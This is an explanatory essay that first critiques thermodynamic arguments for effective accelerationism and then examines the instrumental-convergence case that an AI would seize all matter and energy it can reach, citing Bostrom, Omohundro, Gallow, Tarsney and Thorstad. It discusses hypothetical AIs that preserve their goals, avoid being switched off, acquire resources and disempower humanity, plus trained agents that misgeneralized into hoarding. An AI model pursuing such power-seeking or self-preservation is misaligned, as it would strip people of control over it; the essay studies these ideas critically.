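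Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality behind this result but rejects its usual interpretation. A replicator speeds up the reaction that makes more of it, and anything that speeds up a reaction also speeds up its reverse. If replicators arise mainly by copying, they also turn back into ingredients mainly by copying in reverse, which takes a second replicator. The rate of reversal then grows with the square of the population, so there is no fixed rate δ per individual. If replicators mostly turned back into ingredients on their own, they would also mostly form without being copied, so they would hardly count as replicators.

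In practice, replicators decay into waste by a process unrelated to copying. The half-lives that England used measure how fast water breaks the molecules apart, which is not the reverse of the reaction that joins them. For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky uses the observed death rate, about one in 2,000 per generation, in the formula and gets a minimum of 7.6k of entropy, less than the dissipation from using a single molecule of ATP. A real division produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k, some 50 billion times as much.

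Even on England's reading, the formula sets only the minimum heat that a replicator must dissipate, and dissipating more does not by itself produce more copies. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which derives England's relation in another way, says only that a replicator dissipating more heat has the potential to grow faster.

### Comparing two futures

The equation that comes closest to what Verdon needs appears in Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. An outside force drives a system for some time, after which it may be in state A or state B. The relative odds are

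ln (P_A/P_B) = (N_A − N_B) + ln (R_A/R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B)

A is the likelier outcome if the right-hand side is positive. The symbols have these meanings:

- N is nearness to equilibrium. It is zero if the system has settled into thermal equilibrium within the limits of that outcome, and negative if it hasn't.
- R is ease of reversal, the probability that the system gets back to its starting point in the same length of time by retracing a typical path. Outcomes that are easy to reverse also tend to be easy to reach, because the same barriers stand in the way in both directions.
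- Ψ is the average energy dissipated on the way to the outcome, in units of kT.
- Φ is a correction for uneven dissipation. It is zero if every path dissipates the same amount. If half the paths give off 5 kT and the other half take in 5 kT, Ψ is zero and Φ is 4.3.

Only Ψ favours dissipation. To illustrate this, Perunov and colleagues consider a particle in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal barriers on its left and right. An outside force rapidly raises and lowers both the left-hand barrier and the energy of the left-hand position. Most hops to the left happen when the left-hand barrier is low. The energy of the left-hand position is also low then, so the hop releases heat. If the barriers are 10 kT high on average, a hop to the left is about 150 times as likely as a hop to the right at the most favourable moment, and 27 times as likely over a whole cycle.

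The force in this example moves the barrier and the position together so that R is the same on both sides, but R usually differs between outcomes. A path that dissipates more is harder to retrace, so R tends to fall as Ψ rises. If reaching A dissipates 10 kT more than reaching B, but A is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times harder to reverse, the two terms cancel and neither outcome has an advantage. Perunov and colleagues describe their equation as a summary of the constraints that come from time reversal and the conservation of energy and probability. They acknowledge that calculating R exactly would require every transition rate in the system, in which case one could simulate the whole system instead.

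The correction Φ matters particularly for living things. In a steady state, Φ exactly equals Ψ, so the two cancel however much heat the system gives off. Dissipation counts in the equation only if it moves the system to a new state. If a forest dissipates energy from sunlight for a thousand years but remains the same, that dissipation makes no net contribution.

The equation also concerns how a structure formed, which may be a poor guide to what it does now. A singer's note can make a wine glass vibrate until it shatters. The glass absorbs a lot of energy before it breaks, but the shards hardly respond to the note. Perunov and colleagues give this example and distinguish their result from maximum entropy production.

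Simulated systems have become both better and worse at absorbing work. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated a mixture of reacting particles shaken at a fixed frequency. The particles formed structures that resonated with the shaking, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilize them. But *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* reports a simulation by the same team in which absorbing work led to states that were worse at absorbing it. Jordan Horowitz and England, in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (2017), simulated randomly connected chemical networks in which only rare combinations of concentrations could draw strongly on an outside source of energy. The networks tended to settle into states finely tuned to extremes of the available driving force.

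These results on self-organization make it more plausible that chemistry could take some steps towards life before natural selection began, but none of the simulated mixtures did anything that resembles thinking.

### A tree, a dead planet and the whole universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, tests Verdon's use of the equation on larger systems. It accepts England's derivation and examines whether the derivation predicts anything about life.

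The first test is a tree growing in dark soil, in sunlight. The tree stores some of the light as sugar, burns the sugar later and gives off the energy as heat. If the tree dies, the light falls on the soil and turns into the same amount of heat. Evaporation from leaves does keep vegetation cooler than bare ground, and heat released at a lower temperature carries more entropy, but if the surface is 10 degrees cooler, each joule carries only about 3 per cent more.

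The same goes for the planet, because sunlight would warm a lifeless Earth too and produce nearly as much entropy. Human civilization uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly one six-thousandth of the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If greater dissipation made a planet more likely to have a civilization, the dissipation from ours would have barely changed the Earth's odds.

Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit. Its disc has about a seventh of the area of the Earth's, so the two planets receive similar totals, yet Mercury has no life. This shows how much of the explanation lies outside the dissipation term in the 2016 equation. Whether a planet develops life depends on its temperature, its water and the reactions available to it, which all enter the equation through the terms that nobody can calculate.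 The example does not refute the equation, which compares two outcomes for one system, not two planets with different chemistry.

Verdon's claim is about the whole universe, but the driven version of the theory requires an outside force that does work on the system. The Sun drives the Earth, but as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe does work on it. Without an outside force, a system can only use up the free energy it started with. Stars and planets can still produce complicated structures as this happens, but the universe as a whole has no steady supply of work to adapt to.

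If the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes. The supermassive black holes in the observable universe have about 10²⁵ times as much entropy as all its stars. Growing a kilogram of bacteria (dry mass) produces about 10²⁷ k of entropy, while dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole of ten solar masses produces about 10⁴⁸ k. A civilization would add little entropy by comparison, except perhaps by moving matter into black holes.

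Verdon could answer that he wants free energy to become "utility" on its way to becoming heat. But thermodynamics doesn't measure utility. *Where Is This All Heading?* gives the example of a group of AIs that rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal. The crystal would be extremely improbable and low in entropy, but it might be no use to anyone.

### What natural selection rewards

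Verdon's case is stronger if he makes no claim about the universe and relies on natural selection. Every living thing needs free energy. Where organisms pass on small differences to their offspring, those that capture more energy can generally leave more offspring, as the biologist Alfred Lotka argued in 1922. Life began with chemical energy and, over billions of years, came to use sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire as well. Intelligence helped it use fire, and later coal and uranium. By the same logic, civilizations that spread to other stars would eventually outnumber those that stayed at home.

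This reply has support from physics. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, says that for self-replicators the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts of adaptation "become one and the same". *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives a limit that links a replicator's fitness to the free energy it dissipates. It considers replicators in a vessel with a constant outflow, which washes out the slower ones. This is a better model of evolution than England's, in which replicators multiply without limit and none has to be outcompeted.

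The published paper illustrates the connection with two types of replicator, one of which copies itself faster. The faster type takes over, and among outcomes that are equally hard to reverse, those in which it dominates have also produced the most entropy. But the example assumes that both types are equally likely to undergo the reverse reaction. Suppose the faster type copies itself twice as fast and its copies revert ten times as readily, but reversal is still too rare to affect either population. By the paper's formula for the entropy of each copy, the faster type dissipates about 1.6k less per copy than the slower type, yet it still takes over. Selection therefore favours faster copying regardless of whether it dissipates more per copy.

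Selection can favour efficiency, because an organism can't use wasted energy to reproduce. Microbes that burn sugar quickly and wastefully can outgrow more efficient rivals that share the same supply, but the efficient ones may do better when each colony has its own supply. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* describes a similar pressure towards efficiency in model chemical systems and suggests that it may have helped shape early biochemistry.

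Intelligence also uses a lot of energy. The brain takes about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and a large brain spreads only where it brings in more energy than it consumes. Bacteria have lived without brains for more than three billion years and are still everywhere. Selection therefore gives reason to expect that intelligence will tend to spread where replicators compete for energy and thinking brings in more than it uses. Those conditions may well hold in a future with many competing AIs, but they wouldn't hold for a single AI with no rivals, although it might have its own reasons to gather energy.

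Selection also doesn't depend on whether the winners are conscious. A machine that turned planets into paperclips and copies of itself could outcompete a civilization that spent time on enjoyment. Verdon says such "zombie" intelligences would lose, but that claim needs its own argument.

### From what nature favours to what we should do

Even if physics and evolution together did favour smarter civilizations, it would not follow that we should help them along. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Verdon needs the further premise that we should promote whatever nature favours, which hardly anyone accepts in other cases. For most of history a large share of children died of infections, but that is no argument against vaccines. One reader of Verdon's essay imagined a doctor who declines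 to treat a woman's cancer because the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body could be feeding younger organisms. In 1893 T. H. Huxley gave much the same answer to people who wanted to base ethics on evolution, arguing that moral progress depends on resisting the "cosmic process".

The argument has a problem even if we accept the missing premise. If thermodynamics makes smarter civilizations inevitable, no movement is needed to promote them. As the LessWrong essay puts it, someone thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. But if people can prevent or delay smarter civilizations, thermodynamics doesn't settle the matter. Verdon could reply that thermodynamics only makes them more likely, and that people can decide how soon they arise. He would then need a reason why sooner is better, other than that thermodynamics favours them.

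Others have drawn different lessons from similar physics. Merlo and Barandiaran describe an "accelerationist fatalism" about climate change, and quote the geologist Peter Haff, who doubts that treaties can do much to restrain fossil fuels because growing energy use may be beyond human control. Haff offers this as a reason for scepticism about policy, and few people would take it as a reason to burn more coal. *Where Is This All Heading?* draws on statistical mechanics, as Verdon does, and presents it as one reason to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. The essay argues that even if AI pulls society into a new state, several such states may be physically possible, some much better for people than others.

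Verdon has a better premise available. He writes that staying tied to the human form would be a mistake "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Someone who values intelligence or consciousness for its own sake has a reason to seek that. They would still have to explain how much risk to people alive today it would justify, and the second law has no bearing on the answer.

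## Why would an AI want all the matter and energy it can reach?

An AI with a goal has a reason to collect whatever helps achieve it, and matter and energy help with nearly every goal. This is the core of the argument that an AI would spread across the universe. Unlike effective accelerationism, the argument doesn't assume that nature tends towards intelligence. Writers on AI developed it mainly between 2003 and 2012, starting from a question about what humans should do with the stars.

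### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the universe to a house whose lamps and heaters run in empty rooms. He wrote that "our great common endowment of negentropy" drains away every second on a cosmic scale without doing anyone any good.

Bostrom measured the loss from delaying space colonization in human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at once, so colonizing it a century late would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ for each second of delay. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological people, a second's delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives.

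This looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. Cutting the risk that humanity never colonizes space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. So anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. (Someone who cares only about people who are alive now, or who will exist anyway, has a harder choice, because those people might die before the benefits arrive.)

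The essay was about what people ought to want, but its arithmetic applies to anything an agent values in proportion to its quantity. For example, an AI that valued paperclips this way could calculate how many it loses by leaving the same starlight unused.

### Drives and instrumental goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the connection with machines in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He argued that self-improving systems will all come to act like the rational agent in John von Neumann's economics, which weighs each outcome by its probability and its value. They would also acquire four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. He presented the idea to a conference on artificial general intelligence in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts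 it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with their other plans. He preferred the term "instrumental goals" for goals an agent pursues because they help with its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. His argument rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The goals he listed are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

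His argument about resources relied on the von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. An AI able to make one could colonize a large part of the observable universe with a single successful launch. Because this would take only one launch, expansion could be worthwhile even if the AI had little use for what it gained.

### Paperclips and tiles

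The usual example of such an AI predates the theory. In March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips on a mailing list for futurists. That summer, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a superintelligence whose programmers had mistakenly made paperclip production its top goal. It turned the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

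Yudkowsky later explained that he had instead imagined an AI whose training had gone so wrong that its goal looked random to us. Tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happened to give this AI the most "utility per gram". The wiki article *Paperclip maximizer* gives two more examples. In one, which Yudkowsky described in 2008, an AI meant to increase the number of smiles ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". In the other, an AI converts all available mass into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

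Tiling the universe means converting all reachable matter into copies of one preferred structure. An AI would do this if it valued a region as the sum of the values of its parts, and if one structure had more value per gram, or what Yudkowsky calls "utility per gram", than any other. Matter in any other form would then be worth less to the AI than it could be, so the AI would convert it.

A goal that values variety has a different solution. Say an agent makes *a* tonnes of one structure and *b* tonnes of another, and the total value is

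V = 3√a + 2√b

The millionth tonne of each kind of structure adds much less value than the first. The best division puts about 69 per cent of the matter into the first structure and 31 per cent into the second, however much matter there is. Doubling the matter still raises the value by 41 per cent, so this agent has a reason to expand, but it will not fill the space with copies of a single structure. Similarly, an agent that wanted to write as many different novels as possible could use every galaxy it reached without ever printing a second copy of any novel.

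Even the paperclip maximizer would need power plants, computers and probes until the work was finished. A kind AI that wanted as many happy and varied lives as possible would have similar reasons to expand. In Bostrom's essay, the disaster is failing to colonize space. Whether expansion is good or bad therefore depends on what the AI builds.

### The premises

Put as premises, the argument for expansion is:

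1. The AI's goal gains from every added unit of matter and energy.
2. Distant resources count, either because the AI cares what happens far away or because it can use them for something nearer.
3. The AI discounts the future little, so gains that arrive late still matter to it.
4. It can expand at an acceptable cost and keep what it takes.
5. Nothing stops it, whether rivals, people or other things it values.

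An AI that satisfies all five premises will take everything it can reach. Each premise is false for some possible AI, so the dispute is about how many AIs would satisfy all five.

### Goals with a limit

Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources, because it can never be quite certain that it has made 32. It could count them again, check them against the specification, and then verify those checks. Each test would raise the probability of success by less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep testing as long as there was no downside and it had no better use for the resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the probability of success promotes the goal, then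 so does each additional recount, however small the increase.

The reply depends heavily on testing being free. If the AI loses even a billionth of its total utility for each extra tonne of matter it uses, it will stop once using another tonne for tests would gain it less than that. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the exceptions to Omohundro's drives.

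Many goals have a ceiling that the agent can approach but never reach. Suppose an AI with R solar systems has utility R/(R + 1). One solar system gives it 0.5, and a galaxy of 10¹¹ solar systems gives it almost 1. It always prefers more, but it is much more cautious than a paperclip maximizer, whose utility is simply R. If it owns one solar system and must stake it on an attempt to win the galaxy, it will want at least even odds. The paperclip maximizer would accept odds of one in a hundred billion. A ceiling therefore makes an AI less willing to fight for resources, but gives it little reason to refuse ones that are easy and safe to take.

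### Distance and delay

Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would harvest the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that work out the best use of the planet and defences to protect it. This argument is stronger for nearby resources than for distant ones. Sending a question to a computer 1,000 light years away and getting an answer back takes at least 2,000 years. Some matter is so remote that cosmic expansion prevents anything from coming back, so it would be of no use to such an AI.

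Impatience seems a more serious obstacle. An agent that values each year one per cent less than the year before gives almost no weight to what happens in 10,000 years. Bostrom answers that such an agent discounts the resources spent on a probe launched in the far future by the same factor as the probe's gains, so a launch that is worthwhile today remains worthwhile later.

An agent also has to discount for the wait between launch and arrival. For one that discounts at one per cent a year, a ten-year trip to a nearby star reduces the value of the prize by only a tenth. It could fill its own galaxy by travelling from star to star and building new probes at each one. The next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, and over 2.5 million years the same discount rate would shrink the value of any prize by a factor of more than 10^10,000. An agent that weighed a ten-kilogram probe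 against Andromeda's roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms of stars would send it only if its discount rate was below about 0.004 per cent a year. A mildly impatient AI might therefore spread through the whole Milky Way but not beyond it.

Some goals give an AI no reason to expand. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Building probes would delay the delivery.

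### What if the goal were random?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow mainly objects to inferring "the agent will pursue resources" from "resources would help". He says that being a billionaire would help him with many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. He also rejects the reply that such drawbacks would be smaller for a superintelligence. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a superintelligence's drawbacks are small is assuming something about its desires.

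To see what follows without such assumptions, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. The value she gives to each way the world could turn out is drawn independently of the rest. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one is conquering a galaxy and the other is dancing the Macarena.

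Sia does have some biases. For example, she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance and to keep her present desires. In one case, she can keep them and choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits her to the first prize. If every outcome's value comes from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three, since the best of two random values beats a third that often.

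Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a game offers her a different prize on each of five days. Each day she can take that day's prize or wait, but if she reaches the fifth day she has to take the last one. There is an 80 per cent chance that she waits on the first day, because the best prize is probably one of the other four. But having more choices later doesn't always mean having more resources, or even staying alive. If Sia can only get another choice by surviving a round of Russian roulette, she is biased towards playing.

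A reader on LessWrong objected that none of these models includes anything like acquiring resources, and that one-off choices are irrelevant because instrumental goals are about reaching a better position for later. The second objection seems right, but Gallow's sequential games capture part of the idea, and they support it only where resources open up options.

Random desires are also an odd model of an AI that somebody built. If ten outcomes differ in how much of the galaxy Sia controls, and her desires are random, the chance that she prefers every larger share to every smaller one is one in 3.6 million. But people often give machines goals where more is always better, such as more sales, more proofs or more patients cured. So the first premise of the expansion argument, which almost never holds for random goals, holds quite often for goals that engineers choose.

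In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He treats a position as more powerful if it offers a larger set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer the smaller set. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, since they help with most ends, but he calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than it is for survival or information.

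Most real choices close off some lotteries (sets of outcomes with probabilities attached) and open others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. If outcomes the agent likes are worth 1 and the others 0, an agent that likes all but one should choose the first power, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92, while an agent that likes only one should choose the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11.

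The trade-offs matter less when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power serves nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI with no serious rivals than about one in a crowded world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. The expansion argument is usually about an AI without rivals, which is the case his result supports most.

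An AI might have goals about its own actions as well as about results, just as a person may refuse to steal however much they would gain. Tarsney grants that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would outweigh the benefits. But he adds that, if we know nothing about the AI, a basic attraction to power is just as likely.

### Training is not a lottery

David Thorstad, another philosopher, denies that we know so little. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks the usual arguments don't establish it. An agent that wants something may still limit how it pursues it. Thorstad, for example, is happy to be paid every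 month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

One of those arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI can end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If every way of assigning five different rewards to the five states is equally likely, being switched off has the highest reward only a fifth of the time, so most reward functions favour staying on. Turner later extended the idea to agents that choose at random among plans that are good enough.

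Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the AI can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and the alternatives have four, then by the same counting the AI would go there 96 per cent of the time. Either Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible AI would see that its states are all much alike. In the second case, counting states was never a good guide to the AI's behaviour.

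Thorstad also questions treating a trained AI's goals as if they were drawn at random from all their possible rearrangements. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make his preference a matter of luck. Similarly, an AI trained on a vast body of human writing could learn which outcomes matter. When he gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused.

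What a chatbot says about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act. An AI can also understand what people value without valuing it. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, because collecting keys had become a goal in itself. In another experiment, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and caused deforestation when its surroundings changed. As Thorstad says, these agents were very simple, and nothing they did comes close to a catastrophe. But they show that training can unintentionally produce agents that seek resources.

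His objections count more against a takeover of the Earth than against expansion into space. An AI that would never harm a person might see nothing wrong with mining an uninhabited star system. If probes took few resources to build and launch, a mild preference for more resources would be enough reason to send them.

To keep those resources, the AI and its distant copies would have to keep wanting the same thing for millions of years. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI could give up its goal halfway through the expansion without making any mistake in reasoning. Gallow's result suggests that it would more often keep the goal, but the chance is only two in three, and a million colonies would each have to make that choice.

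### One may be enough

Even if most AIs are content with what they have, defenders of the argument can answer that only one needs to be different. If each of 1,000 AIs independently has a one per cent chance of being expansive, the probability that at least one is expansive is 99.996 per cent. That AI would end up with most of the matter, however unusual its goal. Tarsney similarly argues that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

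The chances may not be independent. A thousand copies of one model would probably share the same goals, so they would count as a single draw. The other 999 AIs might also stop the expansive one, especially if they noticed it before it launched anything. Bostrom allows that an AI that starts late may find that others have already secured everything within reach. He also allows that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence should act if it suspects that it has rivals. AIs with no use for other stars might send probes anyway, to keep a more ambitious rival from getting there first.

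## Does greater efficiency make expansion more or less worthwhile?

An AI that wants more computing power can take another star or use the one it has more efficiently. Today's logic gates dissipate about 230,000 times the Landauer limit, so there is a lot of room to improve efficiency. Some writers' conclusion that advanced civilizations will stay small and keep getting more efficient is true only for some goals, as a simple model shows.

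### A small model

Suppose that

output = efficiency × resources

where resources are the power an AI controls, in watts, and efficiency is the number of operations it gets from each joule.

If an AI's goal is linear and has no limit, so that twice the output is always worth twice as much, it should expand whether its hardware is efficient or not. A star like the Sun gives it 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for 6 × 10⁴¹ switches a second with today's gates, or 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit at room temperature. A second star doubles either number. More efficient hardware makes that star more valuable, but it also increases, by the same factor, the computing the AI gives up when it uses energy to launch a probe. A ten-kilogram probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, enough for 7 × 10³⁰ switches or 1.6 × 10³⁶ erasures. Once collectors surround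 the new star, they gather that much energy in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, whichever hardware the AI uses.

Now suppose the AI wants to keep 10²⁸ simulated people running and has no use for more. At Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain, it needs 10⁴⁵ operations a second. If each operation is one switch of a present-day gate, that takes 6.5 × 10²⁹ watts, the output of 1,700 Suns. At the Landauer limit, it takes less than one per cent of the Sun's output. Greater efficiency could therefore remove this AI's need to expand. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, reaching the nearest star would take more than 40 years, so an AI that expected efficient enough hardware sooner than that might never set out.

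### Cold cities at the edge of the galaxy

Ćirković and Bradbury argue in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that efficiency would determine where advanced civilizations live. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder place. Starlight warms every solid object in the galaxy, but less so further out. Beyond most of the stars, an object's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the galactic centre, so the number of bits a joule can erase grows as the square root of that distance. The microwave background limits this gain by keeping the object from cooling below 2.7 kelvin.

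Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect computing civilizations to migrate to the galaxy's rim, where exploding stars are also rarer. Clouds of cold gas nearer the centre reach about 10 kelvin, but they last only about a million years. The two authors also count the scarcity of heavy elements at the rim as an advantage. Stars lose most of the energy they release in making these elements, whereas a civilization that started with unprocessed gas could make its own by controlled fusion and waste much less. The migration stops because matter also thins out toward the rim. The result would be a compact civilization that is hard to see from afar, more like a city-state than an empire spread over many stars.

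Moving somewhere colder would bring only a small gain. By Ćirković and Bradbury's own figures, starlight near the Sun has 1.75 times the energy density of the microwave background. A black object in this region, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 kelvin, so moving it to the coldest place available would yield at most about 27 per cent more bits per joule. Taking a second star would add more bits in total, because it would double the energy supply.

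The size of the radiator matters far more. Gurses calculates that a sphere needs a radius of 1.3 × 10¹¹ metres, a little less than the Earth's distance from the Sun, to shed 10²⁶ watts at 300 kelvin. At 3 kelvin the radius is 2.3 × 10¹⁵ metres, or about a quarter of a light year. The colder sphere allows 100 times as many erasures, but all the planets of the solar system spread over it would make a film with 1/2,000 the mass of office paper per square metre. An AI that wanted to compute in the cold could easily run short of matter, which is a reason to collect more.

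Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilizations will tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing whatever else they care about, which they call their most controversial assumption. They defend it by saying that a civilization devoted to pleasure and one devoted to achievement would both want the greatest computing capacity and efficiency. But capacity is efficiency multiplied by resources, so a civilization that wanted the most capacity would move to colder regions to compute more efficiently and would also take the extra stars.

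Communication delay is a better reason for staying compact. Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that a highly complex intelligence could send part of itself far away and still work as a whole. Gurses gives the extreme case of a civilization with the power of a galaxy and a radiator at 3 kelvin. It could erase 3.5 × 10⁵⁸ bits a second, but light would take about 50,000 years to cross the radiator, so the operations would be almost independent of one another. This is a serious drawback for an AI that wants to run one huge, unified computation, but it hardly matters for one that wants to make paperclips or simulate separate lives.

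### Inward instead of outward

The futurist John Smart (2012), in *The transcension hypothesis*, proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization abandons ordinary space for "inner space", meaning ever denser, smaller and more efficient machinery, and ends up somewhere like a black hole. He compares this to the growth of an embryo, which follows much the same course in every healthy individual. Civilizations that stayed in ordinary space would be very rare developmental failures. Astronomers could test some of the hypothesis's predictions. For example, radio signals leaking from a young civilization should stop for good as it matures, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilizations would already have left.

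In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) sums up the idea as "our destiny is density" and says that the most complex networks in history have always headed inwards. One reader agreed that machines would succeed us, but expected them to become the dominant spacefaring "species". The reader wasn't sure whether they would be wiser than we are or just corporate "paperclip maximizers" on a larger scale.

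Smart is right that density has advantages. Signals cross a small computer quickly, and chips have improved largely by shrinking. But an AI can build dense computers around a billion stars as easily as around one, so a preference for density doesn't imply a preference for staying put. Smart's argument for staying put depends on his comparison with embryos, which is weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on them over many generations. Smart suggests that universes may also reproduce and undergo selection, but nobody has observed a second universe. His hypothesis also has to hold for practically every civilization, since a single one that kept expanding could fill the space the others had left.

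### If negentropy stops being scarce

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more careful argument in 2011. He imagined a civilization of 10¹⁰⁰ people that runs for 10²⁰⁰ years and produces one terabyte of text. An ordinary computer simulating it would use up negentropy at every step. A reversible computer could clear its intermediate results by running backwards, so it would need only about a terabyte of negentropy to record the text. He concluded that a civilization in the distant future would run short of time and memory before negentropy.

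Making a computation reversible greatly increases the time and memory it needs. With one of the methods Christiano mentioned, a computation of T steps takes about T^1.5 steps and about log T times as much memory. A trillion-step computation would take about a million trillion steps and 40 times the memory. In *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*, Li and Vitányi also describe reversible simulations of ordinary computers as memory-intensive.

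Critics replied that errors would ruin the scheme, because a machine that has made a mistake cannot retrace its steps. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues had already quantified this problem in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*. In their model, a reversible circuit receives all its bits at the start, and noise then flips each bit with probability p at every time step. Each round of noise multiplies the information in the circuit by at most (1 − 2p)², and reversible gates can't restore what is lost. If p is one in a thousand, a million bits of information shrink to less than one bit within 3,500 steps. If p is one in 10¹⁵ and the circuit runs a billion steps a second, the same loss takes 40 days. To last longer, the circuit needs a number of spare copies that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

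The result depends on the circuit getting no new bits. Aharonov and colleagues point out that supplying blank bits during the computation restores the circuit's full power. So a reversible computer needs a small, steady supply of negentropy. Christiano had given his critics much the same answer, adding that known physics allows the error rate, and with it the supply needed, to fall almost to zero. That might be hard to engineer. According to *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, correcting errors takes many extra gates and generates a lot of entropy when the error rate is close to the maximum the method can handle.

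Speed matters as well. Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, find that at a fixed error rate, the minimum heat a reversible computer gives off each second grows with the square of its speed. For a single two-state system it is

Q = hR²ε/2

where h is Planck's constant, R is the number of steps a second and ε is the chance of an error at each step. At a billion steps a second and one error in 10¹⁵, this is only 3 × 10⁻³¹ watts. Small as it is, it is another reason to run many slow machines instead of one fast one.

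Another reply to Christiano was that running a computation more often is useful if each run has value in itself, and not only its result. An AI with plenty of negentropy can do this by pushing a reversible computation forwards faster. Suppose that one application of f in the earlier example, which reached 128 applications in 2,187 reversible steps, simulates a year of someone's life. The procedure simulates 128 different years, but it runs them forwards 2,187 times in all and backwards just as often. An AI that values lives has to decide whether the repeats count, and whether a year run backwards counts at all. If both count, clearing the memory also creates value, and faster runs are worth the extra negentropy.

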